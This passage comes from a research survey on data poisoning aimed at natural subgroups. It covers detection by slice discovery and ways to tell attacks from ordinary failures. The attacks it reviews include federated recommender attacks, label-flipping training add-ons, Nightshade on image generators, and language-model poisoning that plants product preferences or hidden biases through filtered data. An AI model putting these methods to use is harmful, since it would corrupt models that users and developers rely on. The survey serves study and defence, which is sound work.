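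| Domino | 52.5 | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | 61.1 | 47.4 | 60.6 |

With six correct images out of ten, a person could often guess what the group was. However, the settings are somewhat favourable, because the researchers kept only the worst-performing planted group in each one, and the groups come from existing categories or attributes. A cluster chosen by an attacker need not match any existing category or attribute.

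*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering known failures better than earlier methods. The method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the answer from them. It clusters the model's errors by the concepts that contributed most to them, so each group comes with an explanation. The method assumes that wrong answers usually start with wrong concepts, but false labels could instead corrupt the step from concepts to answer. The model might then recognise every concept and still be wrong, and the explanation would point to the wrong cause.

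Slice discovery is also spreading to other tasks. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends it to finding and outlining objects within images, and notes that most existing benchmarks cover only whole-image classification with simple misleading correlations. How much these tools help in practice is less clear. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that researchers had rarely tested whether they help their intended users, and that a group of similar photographs doesn't show a developer what to do next.

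Nobody appears to have tested slice discovery on a model with a deliberately poisoned natural group. The closest tests are the noisy-label settings of Eyuboglu and colleagues, who gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass, which corresponds to α of at most about 0.43. A stronger attack would cause more errors and should be easier to find, provided that the validation set has correct labels and enough members of the group. Yu and colleagues' method returns a set of examples whose size they fix in advance, at 1% of a large validation set. If the poisoned group makes up only 0.2% of the validation set, at least four fifths of the returned examples must come from outside the group.

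Finding no failing group is weak evidence that a model is clean, because even the best of these methods miss many planted failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tool could give developers a false sense of security and advise using it alongside ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative data.

### Telling an attack from ordinary failure

Models often fail on groups that nobody has attacked, so a developer can't assume that a failure on one group is the result of an attack. Rose and colleagues' clean model misclassified at least half the members of 1,602 of the 4,338 groups in UCI Adult, or 37%. This is partly because they put only people with low incomes in the groups. If most married managers earn a lot, a model that predicts a high income for all of them is usually right, but it misclassifies every married manager with a low income.

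Eyuboglu and colleagues collected cases from medicine and elsewhere, and sorted the causes into the three types used in the benchmark:

- **Rare groups.** Speech recognition systems made more errors on African American speakers, whom their training recordings underrepresented.
- **Misleading correlations.** Models that detect collapsed lungs learned to look for the chest drains used in treatment, and so missed untreated patients.
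- **Noisy labels.** Automatic labelling rules for heart-valve defects can overlook a whole kind of case, and a model trained on those labels may then fail on it.

Slice discovery finds these failures as readily as it would find an attack. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to a model that recognises blond hair in celebrity photographs, it found a group of blond men for whom the model's accuracy was 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for all blond people. This was likely because most blond people in the training data were women.

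To narrow down the cause, a developer can have someone relabel a small random sample of the group's training examples. At α = 0.5, a third of the labels are false, so a sample of 20 would contain about seven false labels, and the chance of finding none is about 0.03%. If all 20 labels are right, the group probably fails because it is rare or because of a misleading correlation, though this check doesn't rule out a clean-label attack.

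Even if many labels are false, the cause could be an honest mistake rather than an attack. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of annotators in one country labelling street signs from another. They might give the same wrong label to every sign of one kind, just as an attacker would. The source of the false labels is then more informative than the model's score. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes storing a digital fingerprint of every example and its label, and signing the whole collection. A changed fingerprint would prove that somebody had edited the data after the signing, but a label that was false before the signing would still have a valid fingerprint.

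A developer who mistakes an ordinary failure for an attack may make the failure worse by filtering the group's data. Bi and colleagues therefore advise measuring how often a screen for poisoned data raises false alarms within harmless groups.

Adding correctly labelled members of the group is safer, because it can help whether or not there was an attack. Yu and colleagues added photographs of blond men to the training data, and accuracy on the model's worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding the same number of random photographs raised it only to 42.4%. If the group was poisoned, these examples also lower the poisoning rate, α. For example, if a group has 50 false labels and 50 true ones, adding another 50 true ones reduces α from 1 to 0.5.

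## Group poisoning in federated, compromised and generative systems

The attacks described so far put false labels into a dataset that one developer stores and can inspect. An attacker can also send poisoned updates to a shared model, change labels during training, or post text and images on websites where developers collect their data.

### Federated recommender systems

In federated learning, participants called clients send the server model updates but not their data. A recommender system represents each user and each item by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and recommends the items whose embeddings best match the user's. In the federated version, each user's embedding stays on their device, and all users share the item embeddings. An attacker who controls a few clients can therefore change an item's embedding for everyone, but can't see real users' embeddings.

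Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, describe an attack that promotes chosen items to one group of users. The group consists of everyone who has interacted with all the items on the attacker's list. To reach older people, for example, the attacker might list medicines and walking canes. The attack has three stages:

1. **Imitate the users.** Each malicious client creates embeddings for imaginary group members, who like the listed items, and for imaginary outsiders, who like random items.
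2. **Separate them.** The client pushes the two kinds of embedding apart. It also expands the list with the items closest to the list's average embedding, so that the outsiders' random items don't resemble the listed ones.
3. **Promote the item.** The client changes the promoted item's embedding so that it matches the imaginary members and not the outsiders, and pulls it towards the items on the expanded list.

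If *r*(*u*, *v*) is the predicted probability that user *u* will interact with item *v*, the third stage mainly minimises

$$-\log r(u_{member}, v) - \log\bigl(1 - r(u_{outsider}, v)\bigr)$$

For example, suppose a recommender scores an item for a user by taking the dot product of their embeddings. With members at (3, 1) and outsiders at (1, 3), an item at (1, −1) scores 2 for members and −2 for outsiders. If the groups are closer together, at (3, 2) and (2, 3), the scores shrink to 1 and −1. As with a classifier, the attack stays within the group only if the model can distinguish members from outsiders.

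Yan and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of film ratings, MovieLens-100K (943 users) and MovieLens-1M (6,040 users), and on data from the games platform Steam (3,753 users). They made 0.1% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M and 0.2% on the others, which is about two to eight clients per dataset. The table compares Spattack with three of the seven earlier attacks they tested. Each cell shows the percentage of group members who saw the promoted item among their top recommendations, followed by the percentage of other users who did.

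| Data and length of list | Spattack | A-hum | PSMU | PIECKUEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, top 5 | 100 / 6.3 | 100 / 13.9 | 100 / 34.8 | 100 / 16.0 |
| MovieLens-100K, top 10 | 100 / 38.4 | 100 / 72.9 | 100 / 97.4 | 100 / 79.5 |
| MovieLens-1M, top 5 | 100 / 3.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 32.0 | 100 / 58.4 |
| MovieLens-1M, top 10 | 100 / 12.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Steam, top 5 | 100 / 6.3 | 100 / 9.6 | 1.6 / 0 | 27.9 / 0.3 |
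| Steam, top 10 | 100 / 57.7 | 100 / 100 | 9.8 / 0.1 | 77.0 / 4.1 |

Spattack reached every group member in all six comparisons. In five, it also best balanced reaching members with sparing others, but PIECKUEA did better on Steam's top ten. The earlier attacks targeted all users, so it isn't surprising that they spread further.

The group on MovieLens-100K may have had only seven members, because several of its reported exposure rates are exact sevenths (42.86%, 71.43% and 85.71%). If so, the item appeared in the top-five recommendations of all seven members and about 59 other people. Even Spattack therefore probably reached more people outside the group than inside it.

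The separation was essential. When Yan and colleagues removed all their additions to the basic method, the item reached nobody on MovieLens-1M or Steam. Expanding the list mattered less. Without it, the attack still reached every member and put the item in the top five for only slightly more outsiders.

The overall quality of recommendations hardly changed, so the server's usual checks would probably miss the attack. Taking the median of the clients' updates instead of their average stopped the attack on both MovieLens datasets, but it made recommendations worse and failed when at least 1% of clients were malicious. On Steam, the item still reached every member's top ten under all seven defences tested. A likely reason is that the average Steam game has only 22 recorded players, compared with 270 viewers for the average film in MovieLens-1M, so a few malicious clients have much less honest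 data to outweigh.

### Compromised training software

Attackers can also change labels after the training software has loaded them. *(A)iSpy* describes a malicious add-on that recognises members of a group during training and replaces their labels in memory. The researchers divided each dataset into 40 clusters and attacked one cluster at a time, flipping labels only during the last two passes over the data.

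On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, between 98.2% and 98.9% of the cluster's test images received the attacker's label, depending on the network. On ImageNet the range was 96.2% to 96.7%. Accuracy on all other images fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

This is much more damage than ordinary label flipping did, even to large models. One reason is that the add-on can change the label of every group member it recognises, leaving few or no true labels to counteract the false ones. The timing probably makes the attack more effective too, because no later training on true labels can repair the damage.

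The stored dataset stays clean, so filters, manual label checks and digital fingerprints of the data all find nothing. Testing the finished model group by group would still expose the failure, and the developer can use the stored training labels for this test because they are correct. After ordinary label flipping, a model reproduces the false labels in its training set, whereas here it would get nearly all of the cluster's stored examples wrong.

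That test has to run on clean software. *(A)iSpy* also describes an add-on that leaves the model intact but changes its answers for the target group during use. The add-on redirected about 99% or more of the group's inputs. A developer who tested the same model on another computer would find no fault in it. The researchers recommend checking the data, where software packages come from, and whether the installed versions have changed.

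### Models that carry the damage to other hospitals

A hospital that buys a poisoned model may never have access to its training data. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested their poisoned chest X-ray models on images from two other collections, CheXpert and MIMIC, and the bias largely carried over. They scored how fast the targeted group's miss rate rose relative to the overall rate. When they targeted female patients, the score was 3.91 on the original data, 3.18 on CheXpert and 3.12 on MIMIC.

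Neither of the other two collections included patients under 20, so the attack on that group appeared to do no harm there. A hospital that tested the model on either collection would have found no problem and could then have used it on children.

*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) studied a possible defence for models that predict lung cancer from CT scans. In its experiments, flipping the cancer labels of one sex pushed a measure of unfairness between the sexes close to 1, where 0 means equal treatment. When the researchers first removed information about sex from the model's inputs, the measure never exceeded 0.046.

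However, a model that can't tell the sexes apart could diagnose men and women equally badly, and the unfairness measure would still be near zero.

### Image generators

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written request, or prompt. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacks such models one concept at a time. The target group might be every prompt that mentions a dog, and the attack succeeds if the model draws something else, such as a cat. It works on ordinary prompts, without a trigger.

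The attack works because each concept makes up a small share of the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% of the captions mention dogs. Shan and colleagues first paired captions about one concept with pictures of another. They trained a model from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 related to each target concept. People judged 82% of the resulting pictures to be wrong with 500 poisoned pairs, and 98% with 1,000. These amounts give α of about 0.22 and 0.44, so the true pairs still outnumbered the false ones.

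Nightshade itself makes the poison harder to notice. It slightly alters real pictures of dogs so that the model processes them like pictures of cats, though to a person they still match their captions. On the model trained from scratch, the poison needed was on average only 2% of the clean data related to the concept (α = 0.02). The amount needed grew in proportion to that clean data, so spoiling a common concept takes more poison than spoiling a rare one.

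Shan and colleagues also attacked three public models, including Stable Diffusion XL, that had already trained on hundreds of millions of images. About 100 poison points were often enough. That is a tiny fraction of the earlier data, but the attack took place while the models trained on only 100,000 further pairs. If 0.1% of those pairs mentioned dogs, that round would include about 100 clean dog examples, so α would be about 1.

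The harm spread to related concepts such as "puppy" and "husky". The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL failed to draw what the prompt described, by distance from the poisoned concept in the model's representation of text.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 poison points | Failures with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
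| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Averaging the collateral damage over all the other concepts would hide this pattern. With 100 poison points, the average failure rate is about 6%, barely above the 5% for distant concepts, yet the model has lost most of its ability to draw the 18 nearest ones. Shan and colleagues consider the spread to nearby concepts useful because it prevents a developer from avoiding the attack by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in every prompt.

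Attacking 250 concepts at once, with 100 poison points each, damaged the model's pictures of almost everything. Those 25,000 points were a fifth of the data in that round of training, so the attack was closer to an availability attack than a subpopulation attack.

*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) describes a more harmful use of the same idea, in which a request for "a photo of a cat" produces an image resembling a hateful meme. Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade to protect artists from companies that train on their work without permission. Nightshade is no longer dependable because LightShed, a tool described in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), detects alterations like Nightshade's, reconstructs them and subtracts them from the image.

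### Topics in language models

For a language model, the target group can be every question about one topic. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) calls one form of this attack "belief manipulation". Its poisoned models favoured a chosen product or factual claim over an alternative for any user who asked about that comparison.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could do this by posting comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

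- 3.4% of sampled web pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to select training text.

The product is about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, so they didn't test whether websites would have blocked or deleted them.

They also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each of three rivalries, they used 40 short texts as poison and tested the model on 20 others. The table shows how often the largest model preferred the company the attacker favoured. Instruction tuning is later training that teaches a model to answer requests, and here it used clean data.

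| Poisoned share of the training text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before instruction tuning, the attack clearly worked on unseen questions. After tuning, the largest remaining effect was 3.3 points, or two of the 60 test comparisons, which could be chance. The smallest model kept more of the bias, 7.4 points at the highest poisoning level.

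The two halves of the study are not quite comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of web pages and the 0.1% is a share of text. A comment of about 37 words fills only a small part of a page, so comments on 0.13% of pages would make up a much smaller share of the text. For the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the text also takes roughly a million comments, all copies of the same 40 texts.

False claims about facts are more dangerous than a preference between aircraft makers. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that a small amount could produce a harmful model. In Churina and colleagues' experiments on false facts, models switched to the false answer suddenly rather than gradually. When all the text was false, the shift became visible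 after about 1,000 training steps.

Other attacks target a person. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned language models, includes one that makes a model speak negatively of a named individual. The researchers tested it on 60 prompts that name the person, corresponding to a measurement of target damage, and 100 that don't, corresponding to collateral damage. They call the name a trigger, although people use it in ordinary questions.

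### When there is no correct label

Like subpopulation attacks on classifiers, these attacks make a model misbehave on ordinary, unseen inputs from a natural group. The definition of target damage is harder to apply to them because it counts wrong answers. Drawing a cat when asked for a dog is clearly wrong, and so is making a false medical claim. But there is no agreed answer to whether Boeing or Airbus is the better company, so Graf and colleagues could measure only a change in preference.

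The majority argument changes too. If honest texts favour company A in a share *h* of cases, and the attacker adds α texts in favour of A for each honest one, the share favouring A becomes

$$\frac{h + \alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

With *h* = 0.5, this share is 55% at α = 0.1 and 67% at α = 0.5. A language model learns probabilities, so even a little poison can make it recommend A more often, whereas a classifier that takes a majority vote changes its answer only when the majority changes. Churina and colleagues observed abrupt changes, so real training need not follow this smooth curve.

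Testing by group also becomes harder. A developer can swap the two companies' names in otherwise identical answers and check which version the model gives a higher probability. But a large difference doesn't prove an attack, because honest writers may also prefer one company.

The poison may not mention its target. In *Phantom Transfer*, researchers took answers written by a model with a hidden preference for a country, religion or politician, deleted every answer that referred to it, and trained other models on the rest. Those models still acquired the preference. A filter function would return 0 for every example in that training data, whereas in the attacks on classifiers the poison points belong to the target group.

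### Evidence from outside research

Outside research, there appears to be no published case of a subpopulation attack on a deployed model that documents both the poisoned training data and a measured failure on new members of the group. The closest case is the attack on VirusTotal's classification of one ransomware family.

People do try to poison models. Artists and others downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release, but this doesn't show that any commercial model lost the ability to depict a concept. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads false information for language models to pick up. Such efforts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false claim directly from a web page, so this doesn't show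 that anyone corrupted a model's training. The error also concerned one claim, not a group of inputs.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because a successful one would be hard to notice.
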